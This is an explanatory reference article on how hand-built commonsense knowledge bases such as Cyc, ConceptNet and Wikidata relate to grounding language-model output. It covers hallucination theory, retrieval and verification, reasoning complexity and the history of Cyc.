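# What hand-built commonsense knowledge bases teach about grounding the output of language models

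## Curated knowledge, language models and what grounding means

A knowledge base is a store of explicit statements about the world that a computer program can search or reason with. A few research projects have tried to fill one with common sense, the facts people rarely write down because everyone knows them: dogs have tails, rain makes uncovered things wet, and nobody can be in two places at once. The best known, Cyc, began in 1984, and its staff wrote the statements by hand.

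Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, instead pick up regularities from enormous quantities of text. They can answer questions on almost any subject, but they also produce false statements in the same assured prose as true ones. That failing has revived interest in curated knowledge, meaning statements that people have selected and checked. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) proposed combining the two, so that a logic-based system and a language model could check each other. Doug Lenat founded Cyc, so he had a stake in the proposal. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long criticised AI that relies on statistics alone.

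### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that predicts what text comes next. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model contains weights, usually billions of numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that come next in the training text. In a second stage, developers adjust the weights further, typically using people's ratings of answers, so that the model follows instructions.

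To answer a question, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token from its weights and the text so far. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step involves looking up a record of facts. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, stress that the same mechanism produces both accurate and invented content, and that readers can't reliably tell which is which from the wording.

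Training text also has no labels marking statements as true or false, so a model learns only from examples of fluent language, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains. That is enough for spelling, which follows patterns. Country capitals appear so often that models rarely get them wrong, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Birthdays, however, follow no pattern. If someone's birthday appeared once in the training text, or never, the model can still produce a date, because a date normally follows the words "was born on". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

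A model can also decline to answer, but most tests give no credit for that. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered nearly every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy but gave nearly three times as many false answers. If a model gives fewer false answers after a knowledge base is added, the improvement may not be due to the knowledge base, since a model can achieve a large reduction just by abstaining more often.

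### False and unsupported are different failures

A hallucination, in the broad sense, is a statement that a model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by its sources. Either failure can occur without the other.

Suppose a journalist writes that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a model summarises the article. If the summary says the agency rejected the vaccine, it is false and contradicts its source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this example. If the summary adds that scientists first identified the Ebola virus in 1976, the addition is true, but nothing in the article supports it. And if the journalist had got the year of approval wrong, a summary that repeated it would be fully supported by the article but still false. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026)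 warns of such "grounded-but-incorrect" output, and lists stale or biased sources among the causes of error in systems that draw on outside documents.

A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which failure it counts, because the choice of definition can change the number a great deal. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected 900 answers that three small models gave to 300 questions. A human annotator marked every answer that contained a falsehood or contradicted the reference answer, about 45% of the total. The researchers then had other language models mark the answers. When the instruction focused on whether the short reference answer supported each response, GPT-5.4 marked 86% as hallucinations, going by the error counts in the paper. When told to mark only contradictions and falsehoods, it marked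 48%. Most of the difference came from correct answers that added a true detail missing from the reference. Claude Opus 4.7's rate changed much less, from 49% to 44%, so the results also depend on which model does the marking.

### One fact in three forms

The fact that dogs have tails can go into a computer in at least three ways:

- **English sentence:** A dog has a tail.
- **Triple:** (dog, HasA, tail)
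- **Logical rule:** ∀x (is-a(x, Dog) ⇒ ∃y (is-a(y, Tail) ∧ part-of(y, x)))

The rule is that for anything x, if x is a dog, then there is some y that is a tail and is part of x. The variables x and y stand for any individual.

English can express nearly anything, including hopes, exceptions and doubts. A program can find an English sentence by its words and pass it to a language model, but it cannot mechanically derive consequences from the sentence, because English leaves so much for the reader to fill in. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a horse that someone led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Replacing "head" with "roof" makes "its" refer to the barn instead of the horse, though the grammar stays the same.

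A triple is a fact in the form subject, relation, object. Many triples together form a knowledge graph, a web of things joined by labelled links. The dog example comes from *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016), whose graph uses a core set of 36 relations such as IsA, PartOf and UsedFor. A fixed vocabulary of this kind, covering the categories, the relations and how they nest, is called an ontology. Because categories nest, a program that has "a dog is an animal" and "animals have heads" can infer that dogs have heads without a separate entry. Programs can also search triples quickly, follow links from one to the next, and compare two graphs for disagreements.

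They are also crude. In another example from Lenat and Marcus, every Swede has a king and a mother, but all Swedes have the same king and they do not all have the same mother. The triples (Swede, HasA, king) and (Swede, HasA, mother) do not record this difference. Logic records it through the order in which the variables are introduced: "there is one x who is king of every Swede y" against "for every Swede y there is some x who is y's mother".

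With rules, an inference engine can go to work. This is a program that derives new conclusions from the statements in a knowledge base. Tell it that Rex is a dog and it concludes that Rex has a tail, though nobody entered that, and it can print the steps. Lenat and Marcus work through a harder case. A person sees their daughter take her first step; is the person smiling? Six rules bridge the gap:

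1. People love their children.
2. If someone you love accomplishes something significant and you find out, you are happy.
3. When something makes you happy, you smile.
4. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. If you see an event, you know who did what.
6. A daughter is a child of her parent.

The engine starts by assuming that the person is *not* smiling and combines statements two at a time. Rules 6 and 1 give "people love their daughters", which combines with the situation to give "this person loves this daughter". After about half a dozen more steps, the engine reaches a contradiction and rejects the starting assumption. This is a strong argument but not a proof, because most of the rules are defaults, which hold unless someone knows of an exception, such as a parent who does not love their child or a dog with no tail.

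The drawback is that general-purpose programs take longer to reason in more expressive logical languages, which is a large part of why most builders settle for triples.

### Cyc, ConceptNet and Wikidata

Cyc is a hand-written knowledge base of tens of millions of assertions, almost all of them general rules in a logical language. An inference engine reasons over them. The company Cycorp keeps Cyc proprietary, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be why Cyc's philosophy never spread through AI research.

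ConceptNet, a free knowledge graph of everyday words and phrases, grew out of a crowdsourcing project called Open Mind Common Sense. Version 5.5 combined the project's contributions with dictionaries, word games and other sources, for a total of over 21 million links.

Wikidata, which opened in 2012, is a knowledge graph that volunteers edit, like Wikipedia, and it mostly covers particular people, places and works. *Wikidata & Wikibase*, from Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that leads Wikidata's development, reports that the graph has over 120 million items.

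These stores would help with different errors. The birthday example concerns a rare, arbitrary fact that one would look up in Wikidata. Cyc and ConceptNet hold generalities, and the errors they might catch are more like one that Lenat and Marcus found in an early ChatGPT. They got contradictory answers from it, first that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Success with one kind of store is therefore weak evidence that the other kind would help.

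### Grounding before and after the writing

Grounding means tying a model's output to an outside source of facts. Developers do this at two main points.

In retrieval, a program uses the user's question to search a store of documents, triples or database records, and adds what it finds to the text the model reads before it writes. In verification, the model writes first, and a program then splits the answer into separate claims and checks each one against sources or rules, or with a proof checker. *How can Graphs Help Large Language Models?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that run verification as a loop. They extract the factual claims from a draft, look them up in a trusted knowledge graph and prompt the model to revise any that fail. The two methods can be combined, since many assistants now run searches while composing an answer.

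Retrieval gets most of the research attention. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on generating text with evidence, nearly all from before 2025. Among the approaches that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve evidence before writing and 18% look for it afterwards. In most of the rest, the user supplies the evidence with the question. Ordinary text served as evidence in 96% of the studies, so curated graphs are a small part of this work. Some knowledge graphs are not curated at all. In GraphRAG, a method that Wang and colleagues cover, a language model builds the graph from a collection of documents, and anything it misreads goes straight into the graph.

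A model given a document may not base its answer on it. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) argues that retrieval "is not automatically grounding" because documents may be out of date, irrelevant, incomplete or hostile, and that what matters is whether they support the model's claims. How much retrieval lowers the error rate depends on how often the store covers the question, how often it is right and how often the model follows it.

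Verification has a different weakness, which is that the knowledge base may lack the relevant fact. If it holds no birth date for someone, a checker cannot tell an invented date from a real one. The checker can accept the claim or reject it, but rejecting everything absent from the knowledge base repeats the mistake that Valjakka and colleagues found in automated graders. Sharpton and colleagues are probably right to describe search and similar tools as "relocating the verification problem rather than dissolving it", though an error may be much easier to find in its new place.

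### Value drift

Some questions have no answer in any store of facts. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "What is the current immigration rate?" with "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The second question calls for a judgement rather than a number, and a model's answer to it can move from neutral to supportive while its answer to the first stays correct. Value drift is a change in what a model's behaviour favours, over training, over a long task or under pressure from users.

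Bhatia and colleagues measured how a model's stances drift by asking it 550 questions on 11 topics at many points during training. They took five answers to each question and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They defined drift as the change in the average probability of each stance, which does not depend on whether the answers are true. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, the probability of a neutral answer changed by only 0.01, while that of a supporting answer rose by 0.15.

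Other researchers look for drift after training. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) follows simulated people, each assigned a set of values, through repeated conversations and compares the first two conversations with the whole history. Only 1.9% of the characters GPT-4o played had drifted by the strict criterion. Across the models in the study, though, the mix of values in the simulated society moved away from the intended one, so a low rate of individual drift is less reassuring than it seems.

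A knowledge base can hold principles as well as facts. Lenat and Marcus want an AI's ethics to be explicit and open to inspection by everyone the AI affects. But checking facts does not show whether a model acts on such principles. A model could state a principle accurately and then act against it, which only a test of its behavior would reveal.

### Kinds of evidence and their uses

Studies of curated knowledge vary widely in design. The most direct evidence on how a curated source affects false output is a controlled comparison, in which the same model answers the same questions with and without the source. Other kinds of study are useful for explaining such a result or judging whether it would hold in ordinary use.

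| Kind of evidence | Good for | Weak on |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Limits that hold for every system meeting the assumptions | The size of an effect in practice |
| Case history | Cost, duration and what the builders ran into | Separating a poor idea from poor execution |
| Graded examinations | What a system could answer on a given date | Questions unlike the ones its builders prepared for |
| Audits | The share of a knowledge base that is wrong, biased or missing | Whether those faults ever reach a user |
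| Tampering tests | Whether a model uses the knowledge it receives, since researchers corrupt that knowledge and watch for a change in the answers | Whether using it makes answers better |
| Controlled comparisons | Whether a source reduces errors, and by how much | Newer models and other kinds of question |
| Trials of checkers | How many false claims a checker catches and how many true ones it rejects | Claims that its formal language cannot express |
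| Field records | Failures that only real users bring out | Cause, since there is seldom a comparison group |
| Experiments on values | Whether written principles keep conduct steady | Agreement on what counts as drift |

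## What theory says about the limits of rules and of trained models

A knowledge base is useful mainly for what a program can infer from it. How well the program can do so depends on the language people used to write the statements and how many exceptions those statements have. A language model avoids both difficulties because nobody writes its rules, but it must learn its facts from a finite amount of text. Theorists have found limits on both kinds of system, and simple arithmetic shows what to expect from combining them.

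### The price of saying more

In *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Levesque and Brachman (1985) took a reasoning program's job to be deciding whether a given sentence must be true if everything in the knowledge base is true. They found that the more a formal language lets people state, the harder this is to decide.

The dog rule uses "for any x" and "there is some y", which makes it a rule of first-order logic. No program can answer every question of this kind in first-order logic, however long it runs. If the rules don't use those two phrases, a program can always reach an answer, but the worst cases will almost certainly take an impractical amount of time.

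The richer language increases, in Levesque and Brachman's phrase, "what can be left unsaid". Suppose a university database lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373. A program can count them by counting rows. Now suppose we also know that csc148 or csc149 (or both) is a computer science course, and that csc373 is the only such course with an odd number. The right answer is now three, because csc149 is odd, so the extra course must be csc148. But an ordinary table cannot record "one or the other", and the program has to reason by cases instead of counting. Brachman and Levesque (2005) later named the need for case analysis as a major reason why reasoning is so much slower in some languages than in others.

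A small addition to a language can make reasoning in it much slower. Levesque and Brachman studied a language for describing categories, such as "a person whose every friend is a doctor", and asked how long a program needs to decide whether one description covers another. In the basic version, the time grows with the square of the length of the descriptions. They then added one operator that narrows a relation, for instance from "friend" to "male friend". This made the task as hard as a standard problem for which nobody expects a fast general method, even though neither version of the language contains "or" or "not".

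These results concern worst cases, and a program may do well on most of the questions it is given. Levesque and Brachman accept this, but reply that nobody can say what an average question looks like, and that a robot is not much use if it stalls while working out whether it is raining. A program could give up after a time limit and answer "unknown", but then its answers would depend on how long it ran as well as on the knowledge base. Doyle and Patil objected in 1991 to restricting the language for speed. They pointed out that sorting descriptions into categories is general enough to support most forms of logical inference, so weakening it is a large sacrifice. Cycorp kept the expressive language and, as Lenat and Marcus report, eventually switched off Cyc's general theorem prover because it kept running out of time.

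Writing the knowledge in English instead of first-order logic doesn't make it easier to work out all that follows from it, because English can express everything that first-order logic can.

### Rules with exceptions

"Birds fly" is a default rule. A program given only the fact that Pingu is a bird infers that Pingu flies, but it must withdraw that conclusion when we add that Pingu is a penguin. Ordinary deduction never requires this, because whatever follows from a set of statements also follows from any larger set that includes them. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, called this property monotonicity and described a kind of everyday reasoning that lacks it.

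Exceptions look easy to handle in a graph of nested categories. To decide whether Pingu can fly, a program starts at Pingu and moves up through "penguin" towards "bird", stopping at the first entry about flying. It finds one at "penguin", so the answer is no. In a richer language, before the program applies a default such as "birds fly", it must check that nothing in the knowledge base implies an exception, which is another inference problem. People seem to use defaults to save effort, but according to Levesque and Brachman, the best formal accounts of the time made reasoning with defaults harder than reasoning without them.

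Defaults also make a knowledge base less reliable for checking a language model's output. If a model writes that Pingu, a penguin, cannot fly, the sentence conflicts with the default "birds fly" but is still true. Such a conflict is a reason to check the statement further, but a checker that treated it as an error would reject many true statements.

Rules about actions are harder still. McCarthy's example is a puzzle in which several people must cross a river in a small boat. A rule might say that people who get into a boat and row it across end up on the other side. The rule fails if the boat leaks or has no oars, and no list of such conditions is ever complete. This is called the qualification problem. The rule therefore has to say that the boat will work *unless something prevents it*, and the program needs some grounds for supposing that nothing does.

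The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had named in 1969, is the problem of stating what an event leaves unchanged. For example, to show that a plan to look up a number and then telephone someone will work, a program needs a statement that the caller still has a telephone after opening the directory. With 100 kinds of action and 100 properties that might change, the builders could need up to 10,000 such statements. McCarthy thought the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem. He proposed a remedy for both, called circumscription, which lets a program assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from its information. He described the results as conjectures, which can be wrong.

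### How small doubts compound

Any default may be wrong, so the chance of error grows with the length of a chain of reasoning. If ten independent steps are each 95% reliable, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. At 95% per step, a chain of that length would hold about 0.6% of the time. For the whole chain to be 95% reliable, each step would have to be about 99.95% reliable.

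Many steps in a real argument are more certain than that. For example, a daughter is always a child of her parent. The steps also may not be independent. If the same unusual circumstance breaks all ten steps, the chain holds 95% of the time, but if no two steps ever fail on the same occasion, it holds only 50% of the time. The conclusion can also be true when the chain breaks, since the parent in the earlier example may be smiling for some other reason. Still, Lenat and Marcus concede that logic can go wrong when a chain is very long and each step is only usually true. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that reasons in many steps.

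### Why a trained model states falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, asked how often a model would state falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some facts are arbitrary, in that nothing else in the training text settles them. Their example is a sentence saying who ate what for lunch, where, when and why.
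2. However large the training text, it lacks some of these facts. To estimate the missing share, count the facts that appear exactly once and divide by the total number of samples. The reasoning behind this is that if you pull out one sample at random, it is new to the rest only if it appeared once.
3. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, which means that its probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. A calibrated language model gives unseen facts about as much probability, in total, as they have in real writing.
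4. The model cannot tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, and there are vastly more falsehoods. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

If half of the sentences about what people ate for lunch appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model that writes such sentences will invent about half of them. The share of facts seen once helps estimate the error rate, but the errors come from facts the model has never seen.

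Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". They imagined a test in which a model must sort an equal mix of valid answers and random wrong ones. Any language model can take this test by accepting each answer to which it gives more than a certain probability. They proved that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on the test, so a model that cannot recognise the right birthday will also produce wrong ones.

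For arbitrary facts, they showed that with 99% probability

error ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. Kalai and colleagues summarize the bound by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The exact bound is a little lower, at about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples. With 10,000 examples, the correction terms exceed 20%, so the bound gives no information. The estimate is otherwise close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated procedure whose error rate is barely above s.

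### Objections to the bound, and ways around it

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, though many people have concluded otherwise. Their counterexample is a program with a question-and-answer database and a calculator that answers what it can and says "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is right, the program never hallucinates. The bound allows this because the program is badly calibrated, saying "I don't know" far more often than people do in the training text. Developers can push a language model in the same direction in the second stage of training. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after the second stage.

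In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers. Most tests give no credit for abstaining, so the researchers propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

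*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that in some domains no program can avoid this cost. Suppose a program always finishes, answers yes for every sentence that a formal theory covering ordinary arithmetic proves and no for every sentence it refutes, and may abstain on the rest. Its yes answers would then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which logicians have known since the 1950s that no program can do. A program that always finishes and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some sentences that the theory proves or refutes. The result applies to Cyc as much as to ChatGPT, since it concerns only a program's inputs and outputs. It does not show how often the problem arises in practice, and it does not apply to simpler domains such as arithmetic with addition alone.

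Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model that answers everything cannot avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. A model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, although one that never innovates cannot. More training text alone does not solve the problem if the model keeps producing new statements.

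The assumptions behind these results are more doubtful. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text has no errors and at most one fact per document. Relaxing those assumptions would probably raise the error rate, so they barely weaken a lower bound. But Kalai and Vempala, like Das and Srivastava, also assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves no room for inference. A model trained on text stating that Rex is a dog, for example, has good grounds to infer that he has a tail. The definition of truth is also odd, because it counts some statements as false that are merely unsupported. Das and Srivastava explain that for a model trained on Wikipedia, a hallucination is any statement absent from Wikipedia.

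The bound therefore applies to arbitrary details and has little bearing on common sense. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get sums wrong, or to invent the titles of published articles, which usually appear many times in the training data. Models have done both, so these errors must have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably, so fixing this error would not have required a database of facts.

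There is little reason yet to treat the bound as a forecast for any particular model. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) studied it using statements about films, such as who directed *Dune: Part Two*, and looked only for a qualitative link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

The theory gives some support to grounding. Kalai and Vempala say that their analysis justifies consulting a fact database as the model writes, even one built entirely from the training text. The database can supply facts that were in that text but that the model failed to retain.

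### How much a source can help

The formula below is this reference's own accounting, and does not come from any of the works cited. It uses four quantities:

- **Unaided error (e):** the share of questions the model gets wrong with no outside source.
- **Source error (k):** the share of answers that are wrong when the model follows what the source says.
- **Coverage (c):** the share of questions for which the source holds a relevant statement and the system finds it.
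- **Uptake (u):** the share of covered questions on which the model follows the source.

The model follows the source on a share c·u of all questions, and gets a share k of those wrong. On the remaining questions it is on its own, and gets a share e wrong. Adding the two gives

grounded error = (1 − c·u)·e + c·u·k = e − c·u·(e − k)

This assumes that e is the same on every question. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong, and the source has an error rate of 5%, covers half of the questions and is followed 90% of the time. Then c·u is 45%, and the model's error rate falls from 20% to 13.25%. If a model gets 4% of questions wrong, the same source raises its error rate to 4.45%.

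So a source helps only where it errs less often than the model does, and a knowledge base that helped an old model may harm a new one. The product of coverage and uptake also limits the gain. Even a perfect source, with k at zero, would remove only 45% of the errors in this example, lowering the first model's error rate from 20% to 11%. To remove more, the builders would have to cover more questions or get the model to follow the source more often. Tampering tests can show how often the model follows it.

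Errors are not spread evenly, and Kalai and Vempala's argument implies that they cluster on rare facts. If half of the questions are familiar and the model gets 2% of them wrong, and the other half are obscure and it gets 38% of them wrong, the average is still 20%. A source that covers only the familiar half raises the error rate to 21.35%, while one that covers only the obscure half lowers it to 5.15%. All four averages are the same in both cases. The formula accounts for this difference if the e inside the brackets is replaced with the model's unaided error on the questions where it follows the source. Average coverage is therefore a poor guide to a knowledge base's value unless one also knows which questions it covers.

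Abstention changes the picture in another way, because a source can turn a refusal into an answer. Take a cautious model that gets 4% of questions wrong and declines 60%, and add the same source, covering half of every kind of question:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the source | 36% | 4% | 60% |
| With the source | 62.55% | 4.45% | 33% |

The share of questions with a wrong answer rises slightly, as the formula predicts, so by that measure the source makes the model worse. But the model now answers far more questions, and the share of its *answers* that are wrong falls from 10% to 6.6%. Most users would probably prefer the model with the source, though someone for whom any false answer would be very harmful might not. A developer could also have the model answer only when it follows the source. It would then give wrong answers to 2.25% of questions and no answer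 to 55%.

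## The history of Cyc, 1984 to the present

People have to write the statements in a curated source, so its coverage depends on how long they can keep writing. Cyc is the longest-running project of this kind so far. Doug Lenat began it in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and moved it to his own company, Cycorp, about ten years later. He expected that after a decade of writing by hand, the program would have enough common sense to learn the rest by reading.

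In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Stephen Wolfram (2023) agreed with Lenat that useful AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge, though he worked quite differently. Wolfram, whose company built the question-answering system WolframAlpha, considered writing that knowledge as logic a very classic method that Aristotle or Leibniz would have found familiar.

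### The argument of 1985

In the early 1980s companies were building expert systems, programs that answered questions in a narrow field by applying if-then rules taken from specialists. These programs were brittle, failing abruptly on cases their builders had not foreseen, and every new rule took a lot of work. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that a large shared store of common sense and general facts would solve both problems.

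Their main example is a medical rule. If a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, the program concludes that the patient has x. The rule fails when a patient lies, perhaps about insanity in the family, so the builders have to add an exception. They then have to add others as they find them, and revise the list as society finds different things embarrassing. To the program, "asked in an interview" is an arbitrary label that doesn't indicate what might go wrong.

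In Cyc, the person entering this rule would have to link the label to an existing entry, querying. Querying came under two-way communication, which involves communicating and remembering. Those general entries listed conditions: the speaker has to want to communicate, the listener has to understand, and memories have to be accurate. By negating each condition, the program could work out exceptions that nobody had typed in:

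- The patient did not understand the question.
- The patient did not want to give the true answer.
- The patient misremembered.
- The doctor did not really want to ask the question.
- The doctor misunderstood the reply.
- The doctor misremembered what the answer meant.

One new link would therefore yield six exceptions, including the lie. General knowledge could also shorten the list. For example, a doctor provides a service to patients and so is unlikely to mislead them on purpose.

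Lenat and colleagues expected Cyc's existing entries to make new ones easier to write. To describe Britannia metal, a worker would copy the entry for pewter, a similar alloy, and change whatever differed. As Cyc grew, workers would find closer matches to copy.

Cyc's developers planned to encode about 400 encyclopedia articles of different kinds themselves. Between 1988 and 1993, a team of 10 to 50 lightly trained people would then add some 30,000 more. At one paragraph a day, that came to about 150 person-years. In 1985 an average article still needed dozens of new common-sense entries, but the developers guessed that the number would settle at about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand articles. They said that if the number did not fall, that would be "an interesting finding about common sense", and that failing to get a large team working well together might be fatal to the project.

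### What the builders forecast, and what happened

Encoding an encyclopedia turned out to be the wrong goal, because its articles leave out the common knowledge that readers need to understand them. In one pair of sentences that the team studied in 1985, Napoleon dies on St Helena and Wellington is saddened. A reader has to infer that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. By about 1990 the team aimed to write down this kind of unstated knowledge instead of the articles.

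The team also replaced Cyc's language. The original format, much like today's knowledge graphs, linked one thing to another. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), a second article of that name, lists sentences that this format handled badly. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three things, and other sentences report what somebody believes or comment on another assertion. The replacement, CycL, is a form of logic that can express all of these. To make the switch, the staff had to enter about a million assertions again.

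Lenat compared this work to priming a pump. He argued that a program needs common sense to understand language and must already know a good deal before it can learn much, so people had to supply the first million or so assertions by hand. To show why language requires common sense, he used the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", in which "they" means the police. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. He held that word statistics could not settle such cases.

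The forecasts for Cyc kept changing. Yuxi Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc*, based on talks, press reports and archived web pages, collects many of them.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993, for about 150 person-years | The team changed its target, and had spent about 100 person-years by 1995 |
| 1990 | Enough common sense by 1995 for Cyc to start learning by reading | In 1995 people were still entering knowledge by hand |
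| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | In 2006 a system for translating English into CycL got about half its sentences right |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with the help of volunteers online | About 30 million by 2022 |

The 1985 estimate is hard to judge because the project's target changed. The 150 person-years were for copying and editing articles, which is easier than working out what their writers took for granted. Lenat made the later forecasts after he knew what the work involved, so the change of target does not excuse them.

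### How an assertion was made

Cycorp's staff, who call themselves ontologists, read random passages of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a sentence about someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". The ontologist draws from it the facts that horses have heads, barns do not, and barns have roofs.

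The next step is to make each fact as general as possible while keeping it true by default. "Horses have heads" becomes "animals have heads". A software tool helps by moving up through the categories. For example, "different horses don't share a leg" can become "different physical objects don't share physical parts". The rule shouldn't be extended to all attributes, because different objects often share an owner, a price or a country of origin.

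Describing a single head also requires many more assertions. A horse has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it with another horse. The head joins the body at the top of the neck, faces forward and is about a tenth of the body's size. All of these assertions have exceptions, such as the hydra and the rare animal born with two heads.

Another tool then searches Cyc for anything that seems to contradict the new assertion. Ontologists welcome a conflict, because it often means that each assertion is true in a different setting. For instance, you can usually see other people's noses, but you cannot see anything in total darkness. Cyc keeps such assertions apart in microtheories, which are contexts with their own assumptions. Cyc can list several Jedi within the *Star Wars* microtheory, but it answers that there are none in the real-world microtheory. Microtheories also shorten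 assertions. Within a microtheory for 2023, the staff don't have to write "in the year 2023" at the start of each one.

By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories, and putting an assertion in the right one took skill. Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran, whom Liu quotes, studied the version of Cyc released to researchers and reported in 2010 that choosing a microtheory could easily take a trained ontologist several minutes.

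At first each assertion also carried a number for how certain it was. Lenat explained that builders of expert systems had ended up adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places so that one rule would narrowly outrank another. With dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, this was unmanageable. Cyc now treats nearly every assertion as true by default, collects the arguments for and against an answer, and generally prefers the more specific ones. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, and that most people there speak Basque at home. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, which is an argument that Fred does too, but Cyc prefers the argument from Vitoria because it is more specific.

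### The parent and the first step

The example of the parent who sees a daughter's first step shows how such assertions combine. In logic, there is a person p, who has a daughter d, and p sees an event e in which d walks. A final clause expresses "first" by stating that d did not walk in any earlier event.

Lenat and Marcus spell out the inferences only as far as the conclusion that p loves d. Filled in from their six rules, the rest of the argument runs as follows:

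1. The daughter has not walked before, so her walking is a significant accomplishment.
2. p sees the event, so p knows who acted and what she did.
3. Someone p loves has accomplished something significant and p has found out, so p is happy.
4. People smile when something makes them happy, so p is smiling, which contradicts the starting assumption that p is not.

Step 2 establishes only that the parent knows the daughter walked. Step 3 also requires the parent to know that she had never walked before, and none of the six rules provides for that. A human reader fills this gap without noticing. Cyc may well have another rule that covers it, but somebody had to see the need for that rule and write it, which is a large part of why the work was slow.

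### One language and many reasoners

Reasoning in a language as expressive as CycL is slow, for the reasons Levesque and Brachman gave. The Cyc team spent years looking for a fast general method. Lenat and Marcus call this search a trap because such a method probably does not exist.

The team separated what Cyc contains from how it reasons. People write each assertion once, in CycL. Cyc can also store the same assertion in other forms, each suited to a special-purpose reasoner that does one kind of job quickly. To decide whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover would follow a chain of dozens of links, each placing one location inside another. A reasoner for relations of this kind has every chain worked out in advance, so it finds the answer in one step. Other reasoners solve sets of linear equations, apply the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations.

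Cyc had 20 of these reasoners by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. On each problem, Cyc runs the most efficient reasoner that can make progress, then repeats this on whatever remains until it solves the problem or runs out of time. If Cyc is too slow at a new job, the staff show its chain of reasoning to human experts and ask how they avoid so much work. The experts' shortcut often becomes another reasoner, so people had to supply much of Cyc's speed by hand, as well as its knowledge.

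The team kept the general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat eventually noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, and that this had been happening for decades. The team switched it off in about 2013, and according to Lenat, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

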